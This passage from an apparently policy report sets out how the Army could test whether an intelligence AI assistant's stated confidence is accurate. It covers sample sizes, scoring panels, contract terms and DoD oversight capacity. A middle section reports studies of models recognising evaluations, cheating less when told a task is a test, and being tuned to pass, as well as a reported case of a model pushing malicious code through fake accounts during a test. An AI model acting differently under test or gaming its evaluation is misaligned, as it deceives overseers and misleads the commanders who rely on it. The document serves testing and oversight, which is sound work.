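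The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The numerator adds up to 0.840. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16.8, and squaring that gives about 282.2, so the testers need 283 answers.

These answers would not be independent, because the testers write questions in groups, each about one scenario with its own file of reports. If the assistant confuses two enemy battalions with similar names, it may get several questions about that scenario wrong. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten answers marked 90% in each scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial then needs 538 such answers, or 54 scenarios.

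| Answers marked 90% per scenario | Multiplier | Answers needed | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 283 | 283 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 397 | 80 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 538 | 54 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 821 | 42 |

Each extra question about the same scenario helps less than the one before. At this correlation, the testers would need at least 29 scenarios, however many questions they asked about each. The correlation is a guess until somebody runs a pilot. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed 0.20 when they planned their experiment. At that value, testers collecting ten answers per scenario would need 793 answers from 80 scenarios.

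Suppose the testers choose 54 scenarios, each with 20 questions, including four that the reports cannot settle. They expect the assistant to mark about ten answers per scenario with 90% confidence. If it gives 540 such answers, at least 478 (88.5%) must be right. The plan should state how the testers will recalculate this pass mark if the number of answers differs.

For the decision criterion, two analysts work on each scenario. Both see the same answers, including the assistant's refusals, but only one sees the percentages. Each of the 27 analysts works on four different scenarios, two with the percentages and two without, so differences in skill largely cancel out.

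The Army must also decide how large an improvement the test should be able to detect. To detect a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of correct answers, the testers would need about 229 independent answers in each condition. The 54 scenarios provide 1,080 answers, equivalent to about 372 independent ones after adjusting for grouping, which is enough. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take more than four times as many answers as a rise of 10.

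Having several criteria makes it harder for a good assistant to pass. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of the answers it marks 90%, declines 80% of the questions that the reports cannot settle and 10% of the others, and raises analysts' results from 70% to 80%. If these results are independent, it has about a 60% chance of meeting every criterion in a trial of 54 scenarios, and about an 87% chance with 80 scenarios. If the Army can't run 80, it should expect to reject some good assistants, or decide in advance what other evidence it would accept after a narrow failure.

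### Who decides which answers are right

Intelligence reports can be wrong, so an answer that matches the reports may still be false. Because the scope defines confidence as the chance that the answer is true, the testers need scenarios in which they know the truth. They can write a scenario by deciding what the enemy did and then producing the reports, with mistakes and deception included. They can also use a past operation if later evidence has settled what happened. Testers know the truth for certain in a scenario they wrote, but its reports may be tidier than real ones.

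The rules in Manual 5000.101 offer a model for protecting these questions, though they do not yet cover generative AI. The operational test agency keeps an independent set of test data that shares no cases with the development data, and withholds it from the developer. The program manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the data. The set includes unfamiliar cases and allows for false or erroneous inputs.

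For each question, two experienced analysts from outside the program would read the file and write down the answer, the acceptable variations and the reports that support it. If the analysts disagree about whether the reports settle a question, the testers should first try to reword it or establish that the reports cannot settle it. They should drop the question only if neither works, because dropping every disputed question would leave only easy ones. They should also record how many questions they drop.

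After the trial, a panel of three scores the answers: an officer of the operational test agency, who chairs it, a representative of the users, and an intelligence specialist who did not write the questions. The panel should not see the assistant's stated confidence, because members might judge a borderline answer more harshly if they knew the assistant had marked it 90%. The plan should include rules for partial answers. For instance, if the assistant names the right two bridges but adds a third that is down, the answer counts as wrong, because the commander might send tanks to the third.

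Disputes go to the same panel, which decides by majority and records its reasons. The vendor may not take part. Under the Army's 2006 regulation, contractor staff cannot observe the sessions at which officials authenticate data from the initial operational test. Testers can still ask the vendor for a technical explanation, but in a separate meeting, and the program office should keep a written record of it. Excluding the vendor also helps prevent a biased score. If the vendor could contest every answer marked wrong, while nobody had a reason to contest those marked right, the score would rise even if each challenge were reasonable. The panel should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers it marked right.

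### Scoring a result

Suppose the analysts have to leave for another mission after 20 of the 54 scenarios. The pass marks in the table allow for the smaller trial and the grouping of questions.

| Criterion | Result | Needed to pass | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 168 of 200 answers marked 90% were right (84%) | At least 182 | Not met |
| Abstention: reports cannot settle the question | Declined 66 of 80 (82.5%) | At least 64 | Met |
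| Abstention: reports can settle the question | Declined 26 of 320 (8.1%) | At most 31 | Met |
| Decision | Analysts answered 304 of 400 correctly with the confidence (76%) and 292 of 400 without it (73%) | A gain of about 9 points | Not met |

The verdict in the test report might read as follows.

> For the version tested, the answer to the issue is no. The assistant was right on 168 of the 200 answers it marked 90%, or 84%, which does not meet the criterion's requirement for evidence that the true rate is above 85%. The true rate is probably between 76% and 90%. If the stated confidence had been accurate, we would have expected about 20 wrong answers, but there were 32, and an analyst would have had little reason to check any of them. The assistant recognised most questions that could not be answered from the reports, and seldom declined to answer the others. Analysts who saw the confidence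 did slightly better than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance, so we do not know whether the display helps. We completed 20 of 54 planned scenarios. A trial this small would fail a perfectly calibrated assistant about six times in ten, but such an assistant would score 84% or lower only about one time in 40. We recommend that the developer correct the 90% mark and that we test the new version on new scenarios.

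The range includes values above 85%, so the testers do not claim that the true rate is below 85%. That uncertainty is not a reason to pass the assistant, because the plan requires the test to show that the rate is above the limit. If the testers had ignored the grouping of questions, they would have overstated their case. They would have calculated a range of 78% to 88% and put the chance of a calibrated assistant scoring so low at about one in 200.

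The report should include a calculation that shows whether the panel's decisions caused the failure. Suppose the panel was divided over six of the 32 wrong answers. If all six had counted as right, the score would have been 174 out of 200, or 87%. That is above the limit but still short of the 182 needed, so the finding would be the same.

The program manager might ask to finish the other 34 scenarios before accepting the verdict. This would be fair if nobody had changed the assistant and the pass mark for the full trial still applied. To reach 478 out of 540, the assistant would need to get 310 of the remaining 340 right, or 91%. Even an assistant with a true rate of 90% would do that only about three times in ten, so the developer would probably do better to correct the confidence figures first.

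## How a good score can mislead

Suppose the developer corrects the assistant's 90% mark, the Army runs all 54 scenarios, and the new version meets every criterion. Analysts then stop checking the sources behind answers marked 90%. Their trust could still be misplaced, because the trial covered only certain kinds of question, one version of the software, and answers that somebody could check. The assistant may also have behaved differently because it was in a trial.

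### Field questions that differ from test questions

An assistant's stated confidence may be accurate for one kind of question but not for another. Suppose that 400 of the 540 answers marked 90% in the trial concern enemy units that have been in the field for months, and 140 concern newly formed drone units. The assistant gets 372 of the answers about established units right (93%) and 108 of those about drone units (77%). It passes, with a total of 480 against a pass mark of 478. If drone units later account for 60% of these answers, only about 83% will be right, even though the assistant is unchanged.

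Researchers see similar effects when they move language models to unfamiliar questions. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training models on mathematics problems to state their confidence more accurately. The training also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but stated confidence there still differed from actual accuracy. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the correction method was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than the model's uncorrected raw probabilities on a different type of mathematics problem.

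Probes of a model's internal activity have the same weakness. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes improved calibration on the kind of question they were trained on, but the gains did not reliably carry over to programming and factual questions. A tester who uses a probe to check the assistant's honesty therefore has to test the probe on field questions too.

In the field, this fault would show up as mistakes clustered around one topic, such as the drone units. Testers can look for it earlier by drawing trial questions from analysts' real logs and reporting the results for each type of question. If the mix of questions later changes, they can recalculate the overall result, as in the drone example. They can't do this for a type of question missing from the trial, so the test report should list the types it covered.

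### Tuning to the criterion

Developers use a criterion to decide what to improve, but they may improve the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The draft's overconfidence criterion covers only answers marked 90%, so an assistant that is right on just 45% of the answers it marks 70% could still meet it. It might meet the decision criterion too, if the 90% marks save analysts enough time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers who are judged on the 90% mark will naturally focus on it. Average calibration error can also mislead, since a tool that marks every answer 70% scores perfectly if 70% of its answers are right.

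*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity that tracks whether a model's answer is right is almost unrelated to the activity behind its stated confidence. The paper also shows that the stated confidence can be shifted directly, and uses this to bring it closer to the model's internal estimate. A developer could instead shift it until the tool scored well on one set of questions. The good score would then reflect that adjustment rather than the tool's ability to report its own doubts.

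Keeping the test questions secret may not be enough to prevent tuning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a study in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents about how safety tests are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests. A test plan also describes how a test is designed, and it could end up in a model's training data by accident.

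If the assistant does much better on the developer's questions than on the testers', either the developer has tuned it to those questions or they are easier. For example, 91% of the answers marked 90% confident might be right on the developer's set, but only 84% on the testers' withheld set. Testers should write new scenarios for each trial and vary the wording. They should also report the results at all three confidence levels, with the number of answers at each, even if only one level has a pass mark.

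### Updates after the test

The verdict applies to the version tested. The developer may later retrain the model, replace it, or rewrite its standing instructions. A new instruction to "give the commander a clear answer" might make the model express more confidence without giving it any more evidence.

An update can make a model more accurate but its confidence less reliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 leading language models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a well-calibrated random guesser. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models before and after a common form of training that rewards right answers. The training raised accuracy but worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions. A program office that approves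 an update because the assistant now answers more questions correctly could therefore be approving a more overconfident assistant.

The assistant's log can provide an early warning before anyone knows which answers are right. If the share of answers marked 90% confident jumps from 50% to 65% on the day of an update, and the intelligence reports are no better than before, somebody should find out why. The jump doesn't prove there is a fault, since the extra confidence may be justified, but it is a reason to test the new version again.

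A repeat test can be smaller than the original if it only has to catch a large decline. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of right answers, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, testers need 69 independent answers. Allowing for grouping as in the main trial raises this to about 132 answers from 14 scenarios. A test of this size would probably miss a fall to 87%. The log should record the model version and the standing instructions with every answer, so that testers can trace a decline to a particular change.

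### Questions with no agreed answer

A commander may care more about whether the enemy intends to cross a bridge than about which bridges can carry tanks. The draft excludes forecasts because testers could not score them in time, but analysts can still ask the assistant for them. If the assistant marks an answer about the enemy's intentions as 90% confident, an analyst who has learned to trust that mark on questions about bridges may trust it here too, even though the trial gives no evidence that it is reliable for forecasts.

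Testers may never discover this fault. If the assistant predicts an attack and none comes, the assistant may have been wrong, or the enemy may have changed its plans when it saw the brigade prepare. Experienced analysts may also disagree about what the enemy intended. A panel could vote on the right answer, but the testers would then be measuring how often the assistant agrees with the panel.

Some forecasts can be checked against what happens, such as whether a battalion will cross the river by Friday. Suppose 40 independent forecasts, each given a 90% chance of being right, can be checked within a month, and 30 prove right. The true rate of correct forecasts is probably between 60% and 86%, so even this small sample is evidence of overconfidence. However, forecasts that can be checked quickly may be easier than the rest. Testers should therefore choose the sample when the assistant makes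 its forecasts and report how many could never be checked.

Checking answers to related questions against each other can expose a contradiction, but consistent answers may all be wrong. If nobody can check the answers to a large share of the questions in the log, the simplest remedy is to replace the percentage on those answers with the supporting and conflicting reports.

### When the tool may recognise a test

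Testing against requirements normally assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A radio that delivers five watts on a test range will deliver five watts in combat if the heat, battery and other relevant conditions are the same, so testers concentrate on matching those conditions. But an AI model may detect signs of a test in the wording of a question or the neatness of a report file, and behave differently as a result.

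Whether a system recognises the test matters more for some findings than others. A test of *capability* shows what a system can do, and a test of *tendency* shows what it usually does. Keeping to the speed limit during a driving test shows that a driver can do so, but not that the driver will do so next week. Similarly, an assistant that keeps finding the right bridges in withheld scenarios must have some way of finding them, even if it recognises the test.

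To report uncertainty honestly, the assistant needs both the capability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones and the tendency to pass that information on each time. A good trial result is strong evidence that the assistant can warn analysts about doubtful answers, but weaker evidence that it will do so in the field.

Many models can tell tests from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored from 76% to 89% on the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%. For each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so on its own.

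Weaker models sometimes recognise only the format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 openly available models and found that 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real requests. The best scored 71%, compared with 82% for people in an earlier study. When some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 62% and several models dropped to about chance. Testers can remove this clue by having analysts ask questions in their usual way.

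In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

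The 96% figure is how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was. To interpret the figure, a tester would also need to know how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would not help distinguish tests from real use.

The rate also depends on the test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. But a model may notice a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test questions and ordinary requests, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

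### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as usual, though Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. In a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, open models that wrote about being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that thoughts about being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test, and Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that such thoughts made models less likely to take covert actions.

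An updated model may not respond to tests as its predecessor did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they often cheated, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

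A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always score better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved the scores substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

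*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also found that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests more often when it treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its safety, by 24 to 46 percentage points. By analogy, an intelligence assistant might guess more often if it treated the trial as a test of knowledge, and decline to answer more often if it treated the trial as a test of caution. Either mistake would distort the abstention results.

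Most of these studies measured refusals, cheating or responses to warnings rather than stated confidence, so they do not show how suspicion would affect calibration. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's ability to recognise tests was mostly a poor guide to how much its behaviour changed. A tester therefore cannot correct for a high recognition rate by subtracting a standard amount from the assistant's score.

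A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the assistant treats 80% of trial questions and 20% of field questions as tests, roughly what a model with a recognition score of 89% could do. Suppose it also assigns its 90% mark more carefully on the questions it treats as tests.

| | Share treated as a test | Right when treated as a test | Right otherwise | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
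| Trial | 80% | 92% | 80% | 90% |
| Field | 20% | 92% | 80% | 82% |

This assistant would probably pass the trial, yet it would fall short of the 85% limit in the field.

Model developers and outside evaluators can disagree about what a good test result means. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the newer models recognising the test.

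Developers' own reports may also lack the information an Army test agency needs to decide how far to trust a good score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its audit records. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

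### Is such an issue still worth testing?

One view is that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, prevents a test from resolving an issue about honesty, because an assistant that is honest only in tests would get the same score as one that is honest everywhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test.

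The problem may also get worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, researchers interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about how much staged tests prove and whether honesty learned in training carries over to real use.

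The opposing view is that a trial can still rule out a great deal. Suppose that before the trial the Army thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is overconfident everywhere, a 40% chance that it is well calibrated everywhere, and a 10% chance that it is overconfident only in the field. These figures are invented to illustrate what a pass would add.

| Kind of assistant | Before the trial | Chance of passing | After a pass |
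|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated everywhere | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Overconfident only in the field | 10% | 80% | 19% |
| Overconfident everywhere | 50% | 5% | 6% |

Passing the test nearly rules out the possibility that the assistant is overconfident everywhere, but it almost doubles the probability that the assistant is overconfident only in the field. More scenarios of the same kind would not lower that probability, so the testers need a different kind of evidence.

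Testers can start by making the trial harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Analysts can use their normal accounts, ask questions in their own words and work from report files as untidy as real ones. After the trial, testers can mix its records with records of real use and ask the model to separate them, as Li and colleagues did. Waiting until then avoids giving the assistant a clue during the trial. If the model can't separate the records, it is less likely that a good score came from recognizing the trial. If it can, testers should report that beside the result, as Li and colleagues recommend for safety tests.

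Sampling field use is a more direct solution, because it measures behaviour that testers can only predict from the trial. Each month, testers could randomly choose answers marked 90% from the log and have experienced analysts check whether they were right. As in a repeat test, 69 independent answers would usually be enough to reveal a large decline. Checking them would take about 35 hours, at half an hour each. Testers should choose the answers before anyone knows which are easy to check, because the assistant may also be more likely to get those right.

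If the developer gives testers access to the model's internals, they can also repeat part of a trial while adjusting the model's internal activity, with the adjustment intended to make it behave as it does with real users, and see whether its stated confidence changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues used such an adjustment successfully on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. The method may work less well on a model that acquired this fault by accident.

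A bad result matters even if the model suspected a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the setting is simulated. An assistant that mistakes real work for an exercise could mislead a commander. But the OpenAI results show that a model may do badly because it has misunderstood the purpose of the test. Testers should therefore repeat a surprising failure under more ordinary conditions before deciding what caused it.

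The objection is strong against a single staged trial, and a program that relies on one should not claim to have shown how the assistant will behave in the field. It is much weaker when testers also sample field answers and test again after updates, but that defence depends on finding out which field answers were right. Analysts can usually check answers about bridges and unit positions, but they often cannot check answers about the enemy's intentions, so a change in how the assistant handles those questions outside the trial could go unnoticed.

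## Getting the issue into a plan and making it count

Several officials could put the issue about the intelligence assistant's stated confidence into a test plan today, but they differ in what they can do if the assistant fails.

| Who | How they could add it | What follows if the assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Army combat developer | Write it as a critical operational issue with criteria | A reason to delay full-rate production |
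| Army's independent evaluator | Add it as an evaluation focus area | A finding in the evaluation report |
| Program manager | Put measures in the IDSK and terms in the contract | The vendor must correct the fault, if the contract says so |
| DOT&E, if it oversees the program | Refuse to approve a test plan without it | A finding in DOT&E's report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress |
| Official who decides on production | Make a purchase or wider use depend on it | The purchase or wider use waits |

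The combat developer has the strongest formal position, but would normally start from a written requirement. The process that replaced JCIDS in January 2026 could help, because it favours problems that the services share. Every service has intelligence analysts, so a drafter could propose one definition of "90% confident" for all the services.

None of these officials has to add the issue unless a rule requires it.

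### The Pentagon's manual on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) comes close to such a rule for some AI systems. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions across the "operating envelope" (the range of conditions in which the system works) and when the system leaves the range in which its designers expected it to perform. Testers must evaluate whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react to it.

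Suppose the vehicle-identification tool correctly identifies 90% of familiar vehicles and 40% of unfamiliar ones, but displays 90% confidence for both. A soldier who believes the display would expect 90 correct answers for every 100 unfamiliar vehicles and get 40. Testers could measure this gap by asking soldiers how many answers they expect to be correct for each group of vehicles before showing them the true identities. The manual does not name this measure, but it would apply the rule directly.

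Under the same manual, the master plan must include model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do, where it fails and how it scored in relevant conditions. The plan must also include metrics such as accuracy, precision (the share of the tool's positive identifications that are right) and recall (the share of real targets it finds). None of these metrics uses the tool's stated confidence, but the plan must also explain how the program will derive further metrics for its mission, and these could include calibration. A model card could then give the number of answers at each level of confidence and the share that were right, in daylight and in fog.

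The plan must also show how the system fits the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI:

- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgment and care.
- *Equitable*: the system is fair and unbiased.
- *Traceable*: staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
- *Reliable*: the system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
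- *Governable*: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off.

None of the five mentions uncertainty. A drafter could most easily attach a calibration measure to reliability, because the manual's definition includes consistent and accurate outputs. Traceability offers a weaker basis, which is that an analyst who thinks "90%" means 90% of the answer came from the cited source does not understand the tool well enough to use it.

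For now, the manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other advanced types of AI. It therefore covers the vehicle tool, if developers trained it on labelled pictures, but not the intelligence assistant. The manual is not entirely consistent on this point, because it requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which are mainly a fault of generative AI. The glossary defines hallucinations as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

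The December 2024 edition still appears to be current, although DAU's log of policy changes does not track this manual either.

### Which AI tools have a test plan

Generative AI still requires some testing despite the exclusion. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, Instruction 5000.98 covers every system the department obtains through the Defense Acquisition System, whatever acquisition pathway the program follows. If the Army develops the intelligence assistant as a program, the assistant therefore needs a TEMP or an equivalent test strategy. It is exempt from the special rules for AI but still subject to the general rules on effectiveness, suitability and user trust.

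The position is less clear when an office subscribes to a commercial chatbot. The Pentagon has six acquisition pathways, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) treats four as relevant to weapon testing. The other two are for business systems and services. An office that pays for access to a vendor's model may think it has acquired a service rather than a "system" to test.

Many people in the department now use generative AI through GenAI.mil, which CDAO (2026) describes as the department's official enterprise AI platform. In June 2026 CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for policy documents, onto it. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* reports that senior officials encourage staff to use the platform to help write the 1,400 or more reports that the Pentagon must send Congress each year. Neither account establishes whether GenAI.mil has a TEMP. A drafter should ask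 CDAO for the plan, its approver's name, and any results on stated confidence.

Even a good test of the platform might not cover the use that matters. An office could test a model on drafting letters, and an intelligence section could then ask the same model which bridges can carry tanks. A general-purpose platform has no single mission to derive an issue from, so the drafter should tie the issue to the intelligence section's use of the model, whether the section uses the model through its own program or through GenAI.mil.

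CDAO had counted 378 such uses across the department by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes a survey in which GAO asked ten defense organisations about one use each. Four reported no requirements that matched the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment. Ten cases are too few to represent the department, and the published answers concern requirements and monitoring, not TEMPs. But testers will find it harder to justify a criterion for honesty when the buyer has written no related requirement.

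### Truthfulness as a term of purchase

A contract can bind a vendor even when a tool has no test plan. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies, including the military departments, may buy only large language models that follow two principles, "ideological neutrality" and "truth-seeking". The order is mainly about ideological bias, but the truth-seeking principle also requires models, among other things, to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

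This requires openness about uncertainty but sets no measure and no required value. A model that ended every answer with "this may be wrong" would arguably comply, although an analyst could not use the warning to choose which answers to check. The wording also covers only gaps and conflicts in the available information. It therefore fits the draft's abstention criterion, which concerns questions that the reports cannot settle, but fits the overconfidence criterion less well, because an assistant can misread a clear and complete report and still state 90% confidence in its answer.

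Agencies can enforce the order through new contracts, which must require vendors to comply with its principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to correct a breach within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

The order also left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, and required it to give vendors latitude, avoid "over-prescription" and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. By law, these include systems for intelligence, command and weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. The intelligence assistant would almost certainly count as a national security system. The government might therefore enforce the uncertainty clause against the vendor of a tool that drafts leave forms, but not against the vendor of one that advises a brigade in combat.

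Vought (2025), director of the budget office, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. The instruction to avoid over-prescription made a government-wide pass mark for calibration unlikely from the start. Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Navy's year 2000 certificates showed that self-certification can be worth little. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to adopt their own procedures, so an Army drafter should ask the contracting office which exceptions and tests the Pentagon chose.

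Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 offers another opportunity to get the issue into a plan. According to GAO's summary, the strategy emphasises the objectivity of models as a "primary procurement criterion" and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. "Criterion" here means a reason to choose one product over another. GAO's summary includes no method for scoring objectivity and no required value.

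A drafter could supply both. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI lists the accuracy and uncertainty of information under "objectivity", so calibration is a reasonable measure of objectivity. This argument fails if officials use "objectivity" only to mean freedom from ideology. A drafter should also ask CDAO whether it has set a benchmark. The emphasis on missions supports the draft's decision criterion more directly, because that criterion measures the analysts' finished work.

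### Putting a number in the contract

The draft's overconfidence criterion needs a change before it goes into a contract. In the full trial, the assistant must be right on at least 478 of the 540 answers it marks "90%", which would be strong evidence that its true rate is above 85%. An assistant with a true rate of 90% would fall short about one time in five by chance. The Army might reasonably delay a purchase over such a result, but ending a contract and charging the vendor over it would be harsh.

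The contract could instead define a breach as strong evidence that the true rate is *below* 85%. With the same allowance for questions that share a scenario, a breach would be 440 or fewer right answers.

| Right answers out of 540 | Under the test plan | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 478 or more | Criterion met | Vendor complies |
| 441 to 477 | Criterion not met | No breach; vendor may improve the assistant and request another test |
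| 440 or fewer | Criterion not met | Breach, unless the vendor corrects it in the agreed time |

An assistant exactly at 85% would have about a 5% chance of a result that counts as a breach, while one at 80% would have about a 74% chance. The contract should also specify that the government writes the questions and scores the answers, or the vendor could comply by choosing easy questions.

Other agencies could reuse a clause like this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and urges them to collect and apply lessons from their purchases.

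### Fewer people to check the plan

Someone outside the program has to notice when a plan leaves out an important question. DOT&E does this for programs on its oversight list. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth directed it to reduce its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The table shows DOT&E's authorised civilian posts.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
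| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The breakdown by area comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the total of 126 posts for May 2025, of which only 106 were filled. The land warfare group, which would probably review an Army intelligence assistant, has recovered least.

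DOT&E also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programs for each authorised post rose from about two to almost four. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A plan for the intelligence assistant needs a reviewer who can tell accuracy from calibration and who would notice if testers counted ten questions about one scenario as ten independent trials. A reviewer with too many programs might check only that the plan contains some measure of AI performance.

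Two other changes would make such a trial harder to oversee. The reorganisation stopped a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the Pentagon's test data, and staff had trouble getting that data for about two months. DOT&E also lost secure workspace, which it would need to examine a trial that used classified intelligence reports.

The assistant might never come under DOT&E oversight, because the Army could buy it through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding. By law, DOT&E must approve operational test plans for major programs, but the law does not explicitly require it to oversee middle-tier ones. Only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026, according to an August letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Action officers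 told GAO that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational testing. GAO has asked whether oversight of these programs should be explicitly required.

CDAO is short of specialists too. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to EconoTimes, the council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because staff were busy with other work, including the generative AI toolkit. The department has agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. A drafter who wants CDAO's help with calibration should ask early.

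### The end of public test reports

By 31 July 2026 DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Terrill reports that readers now need a department-issued access card. A defense official explained that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports. POGO, which has preserved copies, argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. People without a card will have to rely on copies like POGO's to look up precedents such as the F-35's false alarms.

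The official's concern has some merit for an intelligence assistant, because if a public report revealed that it was overconfident about newly formed drone units, an enemy would know where to concentrate its deception. But DOT&E could publish the verdict and the number of answers without naming the weak topics. It could also keep the details in a restricted version, since the law already provides for an unclassified report to Congress alongside a restricted one.

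### The argument over speed and savings

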